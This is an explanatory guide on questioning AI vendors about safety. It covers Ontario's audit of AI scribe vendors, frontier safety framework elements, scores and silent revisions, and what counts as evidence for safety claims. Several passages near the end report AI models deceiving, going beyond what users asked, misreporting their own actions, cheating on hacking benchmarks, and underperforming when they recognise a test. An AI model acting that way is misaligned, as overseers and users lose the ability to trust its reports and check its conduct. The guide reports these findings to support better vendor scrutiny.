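# Questioning AI vendors about safety: policy coverage, evidence and independent verification

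## What it means to question an AI vendor about safety

Questioning an AI vendor about safety means testing what the vendor says about its system, both before the purchase and for as long as the system stays in use. Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. A hospital, bank or government department that buys a system decides whether it is safe enough for the job largely on what the vendor tells it. The buyer therefore asks which written policy backs a claim, what evidence supports it, and who has checked that evidence. Buyers have long asked suppliers similar questions about data security. The answers are harder to judge for AI, because a model's behaviour depends on training that the buyer never sees and that even the developer only partly understands.

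### A purchase in Ontario

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes one such purchase in detail. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors of "AI scribes", programs that listen to a conversation between doctor and patient and draft the medical note. Doctors could buy from these vendors under an arrangement that took effect in April 2025.

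Vendors first declared that they met requirements such as security controls, and evaluators then scored the vendors. A business presence in Ontario was worth 30% of the marks, while the accuracy of the notes was worth 4%. No criterion had a minimum score, so a bidder could score zero on accuracy, system security and bias controls and still get up to 437 of 530 points, above the 371 it needed.

The buyer could check some things itself. Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals read the resulting notes. Twelve of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, in some cases writing "no masses found" when nobody had discussed it. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. But vendors ran the recordings out of the evaluators'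 sight and signed a statement that they had not edited the results, so a vendor could have run a recording several times and sent in the best note. The error rates are also becoming dated, because they describe tools in use up to the summer of 2025, as participants in a discussion summarised by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, pointed out.

The buyer could not observe other things at all, such as whether patient data stayed in Canada or whether a vendor's security controls worked. On these points, Supply Ontario mostly relied on what the vendors told it. Eleven of the 20 vendors sent no outside audit report or security certificate, and five sent no assessment of threats or privacy risks, though all declared that they kept the necessary paperwork. Supply Ontario accepted a vendor's confirmation of where the data was located. Vendors had to describe their processes for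 dealing with bias (a scribe may do worse with some accents, for instance), but did not have to show any test results.

In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* (2026), doctors who use scribes called this reliance on unverified self-reports the audit's most significant finding, ahead of the invented notes that made the headlines. They seem right, because a doctor who reads the note may catch a wrong drug, but a missing security control isn't apparent until something goes wrong.

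### Who knows what

Two companies are often behind a product like an AI scribe. The developer trained the underlying model, and the vendor sells the product and may have trained nothing itself. The deploying organisation, or buyer, uses the system and is responsible for the results. Sometimes the developer and vendor are the same company, but the buyer still has no better access to the facts about the system.

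The developer knows what went into training, how the model behaved in internal tests, and which findings it chose not to publish. The vendor knows which version of the model the product uses, with what instructions and filters, and where customer data goes. It may know little more about the model than the developer has told the public. Unlike either company, the deploying organisation knows who will use the system, on what cases, and what the consequences of a mistake would be.

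A vendor can also count as a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, counts a company as a developer if it significantly extends what an existing model can do, whether by further training or by adding features such as software tools. A vendor that takes a model built for conversation and lets it send emails or change records may therefore have created risks that the original developer never tested. The buyer should ask the vendor about those risks, and referring the buyer to the developer's documents does not answer the question.

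CETaS (2024), a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, studied how UK national security bodies choose AI systems from outside suppliers and found three problems. Government bodies often understood the technology less well than industry did, suppliers had too little incentive to be open about their systems, and there was no clear consensus on who should do which checks. The lack of consensus may do the most damage, since each company in a supply chain can assume that another has done the checks.

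Buyers also tend to check only the company they pay. Compliance Week's *CW survey finds compliance teams struggling to scale due diligence* describes a 2025 survey of 181 professionals, most of them in compliance and risk, who said they checked direct suppliers consistently but did much less beyond them. For a buyer of AI, the model's developer is often not the direct supplier but the company one step beyond it. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. They add that auditing the model is not enough either, because a model that passed every test at its developer can still fail in a particular clinic.

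### Assurance and the parties who provide it

A buyer questions a vendor about safety to get assurance. NIST, the US standards agency, defines assurance for security and privacy claims as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. The buyer's confidence is justified only if the buyer has examined something that would have looked different had the claim been false. A good sales meeting can make a buyer confident without providing that kind of evidence.

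Standards bodies sort assessments by who carries them out. In NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a first party is generally the supplier or manufacturer, a second party is generally the purchaser or user, and a third party is an independent body with no interest in the transaction between them. The Standards Portal, a US reference site on standards, distinguishes the second party by its "user interest" in the product. In the Ontario purchase, the vendors' declarations were first-party assessment, the medical professionals' reading of the notes was second-party, and the security certificates some vendors supplied were third-party.

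Questioning a vendor is a second-party activity, but unlike a test such as the one with the simulated consultations, it produces few new facts. The buyer relies mostly on evidence from the vendor and outside assessors. Brundage and colleagues explain that a company assessing itself can see everything but has a stake in the result, while an outside assessor may have no stake but often sees too little to judge the risk. Most third-party assessments of AI still rely on public information and public products.

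The buyer's role is to read that evidence with its own intended use in mind. Ontario did not do this with a second system, a face-matching service it bought to verify the identity of people who use government services online. The vendor supplied two test reports. In one of them, from 2022, the vendor described its test group of 214 people as "too small". According to the Auditor General, the ministry in charge did not challenge the reports and had no plan for more representative testing.

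A vendor that builds on someone else's model is also a second party, since it is the developer's customer. When it tells a buyer that the underlying model is safe, it passes on the developer's claim. The buyer can ask whether the vendor examined that claim carefully or simply copied it from a website.

### The documents a buyer will meet

Answers to safety questions usually arrive as documents, or as links to them:

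- A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models. It consists of commitments, some firm and some loose, and usually applies to a whole line of models.
- A usage policy sets out what customers may and may not do with a product. Most of its rules bind the buyer, so a vendor that answers a safety question with its usage policy has mainly described the buyer's duties.
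- A system card accompanies a particular model and reports the developer's tests, the risks it found and the safeguards it added.
- A risk report gives the developer's overall case, at a given date, for how much danger its models pose and whether its safeguards are adequate.
- A certificate is an outside body's statement that an organisation or product met a named standard, such as ISO 27001 for the management of information security.

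Model developers produce frameworks, system cards and risk reports. A small vendor will typically have none of its own and will offer certificates, contract terms and a completed questionnaire. To learn more, the buyer has to find out which model the product runs on and look up what that model's developer has published.

### Three questions

For a safety claim in any document, the buyer needs to know which policy covers it, what evidence supports it, and who checked that evidence. Asking these questions separately helps because a strong answer to one can easily be mistaken for an answer to the others.

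Suppose a vendor says, "our model is tested for dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities that could help someone do severe harm, such as mounting a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Three quite different developers could make that claim.

One developer has promised, in a published framework, to run safety tests before every major release, and has named the results that would make it hold a model back. It has published no results for the model on sale, and no outsider has checked the model. The buyer therefore knows what the developer promised but has no evidence yet that it ran the tests.

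Another vendor publishes forty pages of methods and scores in its system card, but its own staff ran every test. It has no policy that requires it to repeat the tests on the next version or sets a maximum acceptable score. The buyer knows how one model performed, according to its developer, but has no assurance about the next one.

A third developer gave an independent laboratory two weeks with the model, and the laboratory confirms this. Neither has released the findings, and the developer has no policy on how to respond to them. The buyer knows that a competent outside group examined the model but doesn't know what it found.

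All three developers would be telling the truth. Ontario's evaluators met less dramatic versions of the same gaps. On bias, they had a description of the vendor's process but no results. When a vendor did send a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor's report on a company's data controls, the evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and whether it noted any exceptions, but not whether the controls addressed the risks of AI.

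### Harm to the buyer and harm to the public

"Safety" also covers two kinds of harm that buyers and developers can easily confuse. One is harm to the buyer and the people it serves, such as the wrong drug in a medical note or a leak of patient records. The other is severe harm to the public, such as a criminal using a model to attack a power grid. Frontier safety frameworks deal with the second kind, so a developer can fully follow an excellent framework without having promised anything about whether its model can tell two similar drug names apart.

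Brundage and colleagues divide the risks that an auditor should examine into four groups, which differ in how much they threaten the buyer and its users or the wider public. Deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks, mostly threatens the public. Social effects, such as addiction to AI or a system that makes self-harm easier, affect users first. Information security failures can harm both, since stolen customer data hurts the buyer and a stolen model could put a dangerous tool in anyone's hands. The fourth group, unintended behaviour, can also harm both. It includes ordinary unreliability and systems that pursue the wrong goal, which could damage one company's files or do harm far outside that company.

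A buyer therefore has reason to ask about both harm to its own users and risk to the public. It is directly responsible for harm to its users, and few others will look into that harm for its particular use. Public risk matters to the buyer partly because the two overlap, and partly because a developer that is careless about the gravest dangers gives its customers little reason to trust its care over smaller ones. That second reason is only an inference about the developer's character, so the buyer still has to ask about its own use directly.

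### How many organisations ask

Few organisations seem to do much questioning of this kind. In *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails*, Jaeger (2026) reported in November on a survey for the trade publication Compliance Week. More than half of the organisations surveyed used AI to help vet their suppliers and other third parties, but only 38% tracked how those third parties use or govern AI.

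An organisation could probably count as tracking if it only kept a list of suppliers whose products contain AI. The figure also includes third parties of every kind, even those that use AI without selling it. The share of organisations that ask AI vendors for policies, evidence and outside verification is presumably smaller.

Earlier surveys had similar results. Ethisphere's *Ethics & Compliance Teams Are Exposed on AI Third-Party Governance* (2025) reports that 15% of companies have AI safeguards in their codes of conduct for third parties. Ethisphere reports elsewhere that 35% include AI risk in their ethics and compliance checks on third parties. Ncontracts, a risk-management company with a commercial interest in the subject, surveyed 173 people in US financial services around the turn of 2026. MBA NewsLink's *AI Vendor Risk Ties Cybersecurity as Top Concern for Financial Institutions*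 reports that 72% of them only partly knew which of their vendors used AI.

The most informative figures come from British finance, a closely regulated industry with more practice than most at checking suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports on a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that mattered most to the firms, a figure also reported in Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026). Only 24% of firms said they understood these systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety and security, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. The exact percentages deserve some caution because they are self-reported and about 100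 firms completed the full questionnaire. If anything, firms answering their own regulator had a reason to overstate their understanding.

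## Which safety elements a vendor's policy covers

When a vendor points to a safety policy, the buyer still has to find out which elements, risks, models and uses it covers. Elements are the components of the policy, such as a rule for stopping a release. Risks are the harms it deals with. Models are the versions and products that fall under it. Uses are the settings in which it applies, which may include the developer's internal work or be limited to public release.

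A few words can move a product outside the policy. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tracked how developers rewrite their frameworks and found that by late March 2025 Meta had replaced its framework file without changing the version number. The new file no longer applied to models that match the most capable ones on the market, only to those that exceed them. A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) probably matters to more buyers, because it concerns kinds of models that commercial products often run on. These are models that have been distilled (used to train a smaller model), fine-tuned (trained further for a particular job) or quantised (compressed). Zhu notes that they will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original model was below OpenAI's "High" danger level.

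Uses are easy to overlook because most frameworks apply to the model and include little about what customers do with it. NVIDIA's framework is an exception because its risk categories depend partly on the intended use and on how much the system does without supervision.

### The nine common elements

The most widely used list of elements comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and proposed this type of policy in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frontier safety frameworks that developers had published by December 2025 and lists nine elements that recur across them.

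A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk unless the developer adds protections. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. Nine of the twelve policies have thresholds; the exceptions are Cohere's, Naver's and NVIDIA's. Much of the rest of a policy depends on thresholds, because a developer without them hasn't committed to act on any particular test result.

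Eleven of the twelve policies cover model weight security, which means guarding the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. All twelve policies include deployment mitigations, which are measures against misuse of a released model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who gets access.

Nine policies include conditions for halting deployment, which commit the developer to hold a model back if dangerous abilities appear before the protections are ready. Eight include conditions for halting development, which go further and commit the developer to stop work on the model itself. Amazon, Naver and xAI had only a deployment rule, Magic and NVIDIA had only a development rule, and Cohere had neither. The deployment rule matters more directly to a buyer because it decides whether a dangerous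 version can reach the product.

Full capability elicitation means testing hard enough to bring out everything a model can do. A tester who gives the model no tools, or who mistakes a refusal for inability, will conclude that it is safer than it is. Only seven policies cover elicitation, the lowest count for any of the nine elements. Nine policies cover the timing and frequency of evaluations, which determines when the developer must test again. Anthropic's policy at the time required new tests after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the computing effort behind a model, or six months of accumulated improvements.

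All twelve policies have the last two elements, accountability (who oversees the policy, inside or outside the company) and a process for updating the policy. METR defines both as intentions, but defines the halting conditions as commitments. That difference may explain some of the pattern in the counts, because a developer gives up little by intending to improve its oversight, while a halting rule could stop it from launching a product.

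### Which risks the policies name

Most of the frameworks concentrate on biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, covered only cyberattacks and biological threats, and Meta covered only those and chemical threats. Google DeepMind covered five areas, including manipulation of people and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Cohere's list is quite different from the others and includes malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.

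A listed risk may also have no threshold. METR counts cyber operations among the risks in Anthropic's policy at the time, but Anthropic had listed them only as a capability that needed more investigation.

Even when two developers name the same risk, they may measure different things. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI's test measured how well the safeguards held, requiring that the model answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions. Amazon's test measured what the model could do, asking whether it could enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. A vendor could truthfully tell a buyer that either policy "covers biological weapons".

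### Half of the policies have changed

Several developers have replaced their policies since METR made its counts. METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, five versions after the one included in the counts. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have also issued new versions, according to Zhu's list, which runs to September 2026. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and in May 2026 added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet new legal requirements.

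Some of the revisions affect the elements that METR counted. Until version 2.2, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what its security could handle. Since version 3.0, it has promised to delay development as needed if it is in the lead and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Meta's rule for models at its high-risk level changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Naver had aimed to test every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Its policy now calls for assessments before launch and evaluations afterwards.

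A yes-or-no count might be the same after all these changes, since each company still has something under the heading. METR's list is therefore a good checklist, but the buyer has to fill it in from the current policy.

### From "must" to "may"

Two policies can contain the same element but differ greatly in how strongly they commit the vendor to it. Zhu ranks the wording of commitments in four levels, from strongest to weakest: (1) "must", "will" and plain statements of practice; (2) "intend", "aim" and "expect"; (3) "may", "could" and "consider"; and (4) "recommend" and "encourage".

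OpenAI's rule on release is the strongest kind of commitment: "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. xAI's wording on shutdown was much weaker, saying that if a risk was "material and unjustifiable", xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Both companies could tell a buyer that they have a policy for stopping a dangerous model.

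Even where OpenAI's policy uses firm verbs, OpenAI decides what "sufficiently" means. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the passages on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

Commitments can also weaken from one version of a policy to the next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares successive versions from two developers. Google DeepMind first wrote that its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated through red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. In the next version, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI first committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but six months later wrote "we may notify".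 It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

Developers can reasonably defend loose wording, because nobody yet knows which safeguards will work on future models, and a rigid promise made too early may turn out to be the wrong one. Stelling and colleagues accept that some discretion may be pragmatic. But loose wording means outsiders can't tell in advance what the developer will do or judge afterwards whether it kept its word.

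Some commitments also depend on what other companies do. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. Critics worry that each developer will use its rivals' lower standards to justify lowering its own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has answered that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if its competitors press ahead. Under such a clause, a developer can weaken its requirements because of another company's actions without breaking its commitment.

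### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, also tried to measure the strength of all twelve frameworks. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving lower marks for discretionary language. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

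The table sets these scores beside the number of METR's elements in each policy.

| Developer | METR's elements present (of nine) | Overall score, Stelling and colleagues | New version since METR's count, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | No, but a second framework |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | No |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | Yes |
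| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | Yes |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | No |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | Yes |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | No |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | No |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | No |

Policies with more elements tend to score higher, but the six that contain all nine range from 18% to 34%. A policy can evidently contain every element even if many of them are weak.

The frameworks scored best on explaining how the company decides whether to release a model, with ten of the twelve earning at least half marks. They scored badly wherever a criterion required something an outsider could measure. No developer scored above 10% for setting numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Commitments to withdraw a released model were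 also weak. OpenAI did not address withdrawal, and Anthropic mentioned it as a last resort. Buyers have another reason to ask about withdrawal, because a product may stop working when the model it runs on is withdrawn.

Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so a score of 34% doesn't mean that a company is a third as safe as it should be. They scored documents, so a careless developer that writes well would score higher than a careful one that publishes little. xAI, for instance, released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a report on the model and its tests), although its framework committed it to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since rewritten.

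A developer would score 54% if it adopted the best wording that any of the twelve already uses on each criterion. This may be the most useful number for a buyer, because when a vendor says that a commitment is impractical, the buyer can often point to a competitor that has made it. However, Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company further from the frontier may find an ambitious promise easier to publish because it faces less pressure to carry it out.

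### Changes that developers do not point out

A buyer who reads a policy once may be relying on a commitment that the developer has since loosened. Developers usually publish a changelog or blog post describing what changed, and it's natural to read that instead of comparing two long documents. Zhu measured how much a buyer would miss by doing so.

The study defines a silent revision as a material change to a commitment that the developer's own account does not identify. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what happens as a result. Better phrasing or a new section number doesn't count.

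Some accounts identify a change only in part. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", so a reader learns that the schedule moved but not that it became slower. Zhu therefore calculates two rates. If *M* is the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number that the account identifies in part and *S* the number that it does not identify at all, then:

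strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) ÷ *M*

lenient silent revision rate = *S* ÷ *M*

Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. xAI had published no account of its changes, so the rates exclude its four pairs. The other eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partly announced. The strict rate counts both groups and is 64% (252 of 392), while the lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 30% (118 of 392).

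OpenAI had committed to continue giving external researchers and governments access to its models for testing. The next version of its policy kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the difference. In a subtler change, Google DeepMind removed the number and the dates from a threshold it had set at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020–2024. Its announcement described the definitions as "sharpened".

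Across all twelve pairs, 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less prominent place, such as a companion document. The frameworks also added 173 entirely new commitments. When these are included, just under half of all material changes loosened a commitment.

On the strict reading, weakened commitments were also more likely to go unannounced than strengthened ones (70% versus 52%). On the lenient reading, the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Developers therefore seem to mention the area in which they weakened a commitment, but often without making clear that they weakened it. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and the people who write changelogs may just be more interested in what they added.

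The study's main weakness is that no second person coded the commitments independently, and that Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, helped to sort all 710 in the first pass. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the decisions individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to one change. Further runs by Claude models led to more corrections.

The models agreed closely with Zhu's final codes on whether a change was material and which way it went. They agreed much less on whether the developer had announced it, falling below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. This mainly affects the lenient rate, which the corrections lowered from 53% to 30%. They lowered the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. A buyer can put a fair amount of weight on the strict rate as a rough estimate, but less on the lenient one.

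The best way to see how a policy has changed is a redline, a copy with every edit marked. Of the seven developers, only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it did not publish one for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both require developers to explain their revisions, but neither requires a list of every changed commitment. A buyer can easily find the changes itself by saving a dated copy of the policy on the day it signs the contract and using software to compare it with each new version.

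### A standard that stopped a release

Safety policies can still hold a developer back. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a major product, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

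OpenAI cancelled a flagship release weeks before launch. The model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception, and it went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. It also did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes these as covering whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions. Because cancelling so late is expensive, the decision is better evidence than any sentence in a policy that OpenAI applies a safety standard in practice.

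It is less clear whether the published policy was the standard in question. The Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of danger: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI mentions deception there only under "research categories", which it wants to study further and which don't carry the same rule against deployment. A buyer who had read the framework closely could not have predicted that deception would stop a release. The episode suggests that OpenAI applies safety standards beyond those in its main public framework. That is partly reassuring, but customers can't hold a company to standards they haven't seen.

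An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, shows more clearly how OpenAI applies its published framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its framework, in a coming model. Four weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

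Under the framework, a Critical model needs safeguards even during development, but OpenAI may release it once it judges the risk sufficiently reduced, so a buyer can't assume that a Critical model will not be sold. A framework can also become outdated as models advance. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that during the same weeks, OpenAI described its original framework, written largely in 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own.

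### A vendor with no frontier model

If a company sells an AI scribe built on someone else's model, a buyer should look for a frontier safety framework from the model's developer. The scribe company has no weapons threshold to set, so the buyer shouldn't mark it down for lacking a framework of its own.

Some AI developers have not published a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues list six that promised one at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and had not published it, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. A product built on one of these developers' models may work well, but its vendor has no frontier commitments to pass on.

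Even if the model's developer has a safety framework, it may not cover the vendor's use of the model. If the vendor fine-tuned the model, the developer may not treat the result as needing new safety measures. If the vendor downloaded the weights and runs the model on its own computers, it has to replace any protection that depended on the developer's service, such as monitoring for misuse.

A small vendor can still have a safety policy for its own part of the product, and METR has drafted an example framework for developers below the frontier, though only as an illustration. Most of the nine elements can be scaled down. For a scribe, a threshold could be the rate of wrong drug names at which the vendor switches off automatic drafting. Elicitation could mean testing with strong accents and background noise instead of clean recordings, and evaluation timing could mean repeating the tests whenever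 the developer updates the model. A vendor that can answer in this detail tells the buyer more than one that forwards a famous developer's framework.

### A strong framework that omits the buyer's risk

In the opposite case, the vendor's developer has one of the best frameworks available, but it omits the harm the buyer fears most. For example, a lender might want an assistant to talk to customers who are in debt, but worry that it will persuade them to take loans they can't afford. OpenAI's framework included persuasion as a category until April 2025, when OpenAI removed it, arguing that the framework is for severe harms of a specific kind and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this argument unconvincing.

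A year later, "harmful manipulation" appeared as one of four risk areas in OpenAI's second document, the Frontier Governance Framework. A vendor using an OpenAI model could therefore truthfully tell the lender either that the developer's framework leaves persuasion out or that it includes manipulation, depending on which document it cited. Even a framework that includes manipulation may not help the lender much, because developers that include it tend to have large-scale harm in mind. Google DeepMind, for example, describes a model that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so add to harm "at severe scale". Harm to one lender's customers is unlikely to reach that scale.

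Rankings can mislead here too. Cohere came last in the scoring by Stelling and colleagues, but its framework lists illegal discrimination and insecure code as risks. An employer screening job applicants or a company writing software might care more about those than about nuclear weapons. Cohere's low score means that its written process for managing catastrophic risk is limited, which is little help in judging whether it is the wrong supplier for that employer.

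If a policy doesn't mention a risk, the developer has made no commitment about it in that document. The omission doesn't show that the risk is high. The buyer should ask whether another document covers the risk and, if none does, record it as uncovered and plan to test for it directly.

### Coverage questions to ask

Buyers can ask these questions of a large developer or, with less at stake, of a vendor that builds on someone else's model. For each question, the buyer should ask for the relevant sentence in the policy as well as the vendor's summary of it.

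- Which model and version does the product run on, and which policy applies to it? The answer should include the policy's title, version number and date.
- Does that policy still apply after the changes you made to the model? Fine-tuning, compression and hosting on the vendor's own machines all matter here.
- Does the policy name the harm we are most worried about, and how does it define that harm? A matching word such as "manipulation" isn't enough.
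- Does it cover our use, including any actions the system will take without a person checking them?
- What test result would make you or the developer delay, restrict or withdraw the model, and who makes that decision? If the answer is "we would look at it case by case", the policy probably has no working threshold.
- Is the commitment a "will" or a "may", and does it depend on what competitors do?
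- When must the tests be repeated? A fixed interval or a defined trigger is worth more than "regularly".
- What has changed since the previous version, and which commitments became weaker? A vendor that can't produce a marked-up copy should at least be able to supply both versions.
- Has the policy ever changed a decision about a release? A specific case, with a date and a cost to the company, is hard to invent, although a young vendor may honestly have none.

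## What counts as evidence for a safety claim

A policy can commit a developer to test its models, but the buyer still needs to know what the tests found. Vendors can usually send some evidence on request, such as a score, a summary of tests or a description of their procedures. It is harder to judge how much of the safety claim that material supports.

### The parts of a claim

"Our assistant refuses 99% of jailbreak attempts" leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know, though it sounds precise. A complete safety claim has seven parts, shown in the table for an invented product.

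| Part of the claim | What a complete version would state |
|---|---|
| Object and version | The assistant as sold on 1 November, running version 4.2 of the model |
| Risk | Users obtaining instructions for making illegal drugs |
| Test | 1,000 different attack prompts, each tried once, with two people grading every reply |
| Result | 990 refusals and 10 harmful answers |
| Threshold | The vendor had decided beforehand to delay the release if more than 2% of attacks succeeded |
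| Safeguards | Refusal training and the output filter were on, and account monitoring was off |
| Remaining uncertainty | The true failure rate for such attacks is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, and nobody tested long conversations or languages other than English |

A safety threshold matters when a vendor goes from reporting a test result to calling its product safe. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues call the first a descriptive claim and the second a normative one in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a position paper addressed to a leading AI research conference. A refusal rate of 99% might be plenty for one product and far too low for another, so the number alone doesn't show whether a product is safe enough. A vendor that picks its threshold after seeing the result can always pick one that its product meets. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System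 Card* (2026) helpfully lists the evaluations used to assess each danger level separately from "additional informational assessments".

Safeguards can change what a test result means. In December 2026 AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The results are therefore evidence of what the models can do, but not of what a customer could get the public versions to do.

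Vishwarupe and colleagues use an invented example to show how much a headline result can leave out. A developer reports that its model stayed below a danger threshold for weapons of mass destruction on 2,400 prompts. The accompanying statement of scope adds that the model had no tools, and that nobody had estimated how often the AI judge graded an answer wrongly. With tools, the model might have crossed the threshold.

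### A process and its results

Vendors often answer a safety question by describing a procedure, as Ontario's scribe vendors did when asked about bias. The description is evidence that the procedure exists, but the buyer needs separate evidence that it works.

Suppose a scribe vendor says that a doctor reviews every note before it enters the patient's record. A screenshot of the approval button shows that the product includes this step. Usage logs would show how long doctors spend on each note. If they typically approve a long note within two seconds, they probably aren't reading it. To find out whether the review catches mistakes, the vendor could plant 50 known errors in practice notes and count how many the doctors find. If they find 20, the review misses most errors.

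Evidence about a vendor's safety process has some value, especially for failures too rare or too dangerous to test directly. But a buyer who asks about results should not accept a description of a procedure as the answer.

### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Because any model can attempt the same tasks, benchmarks are good for comparing products and for checking whether a new version is worse than the last. They can't show how a model handles cases unlike those in the set, and a model can score well without doing the task properly.

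In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models for the security company Dreadnode on 23 hacking tasks and audited all 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately. They passed the others by cheating, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

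This kind of cheating can make a product look worse or better than it is, depending on the claim. In a test of hacking ability, it makes a model look too dangerous. If a vendor cites a coding benchmark to show that its software agent is reliable, it makes the agent look more reliable than it is.

A low reported rate of cheating may also mean that the testers missed it. NIST says its counts include only the cheating its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reviews its test runs may miss some cases.

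Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concludes that this has become more common and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", so a buyer can reasonably ask other developers what they did about the problem.

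### Red-teaming and safeguard tests

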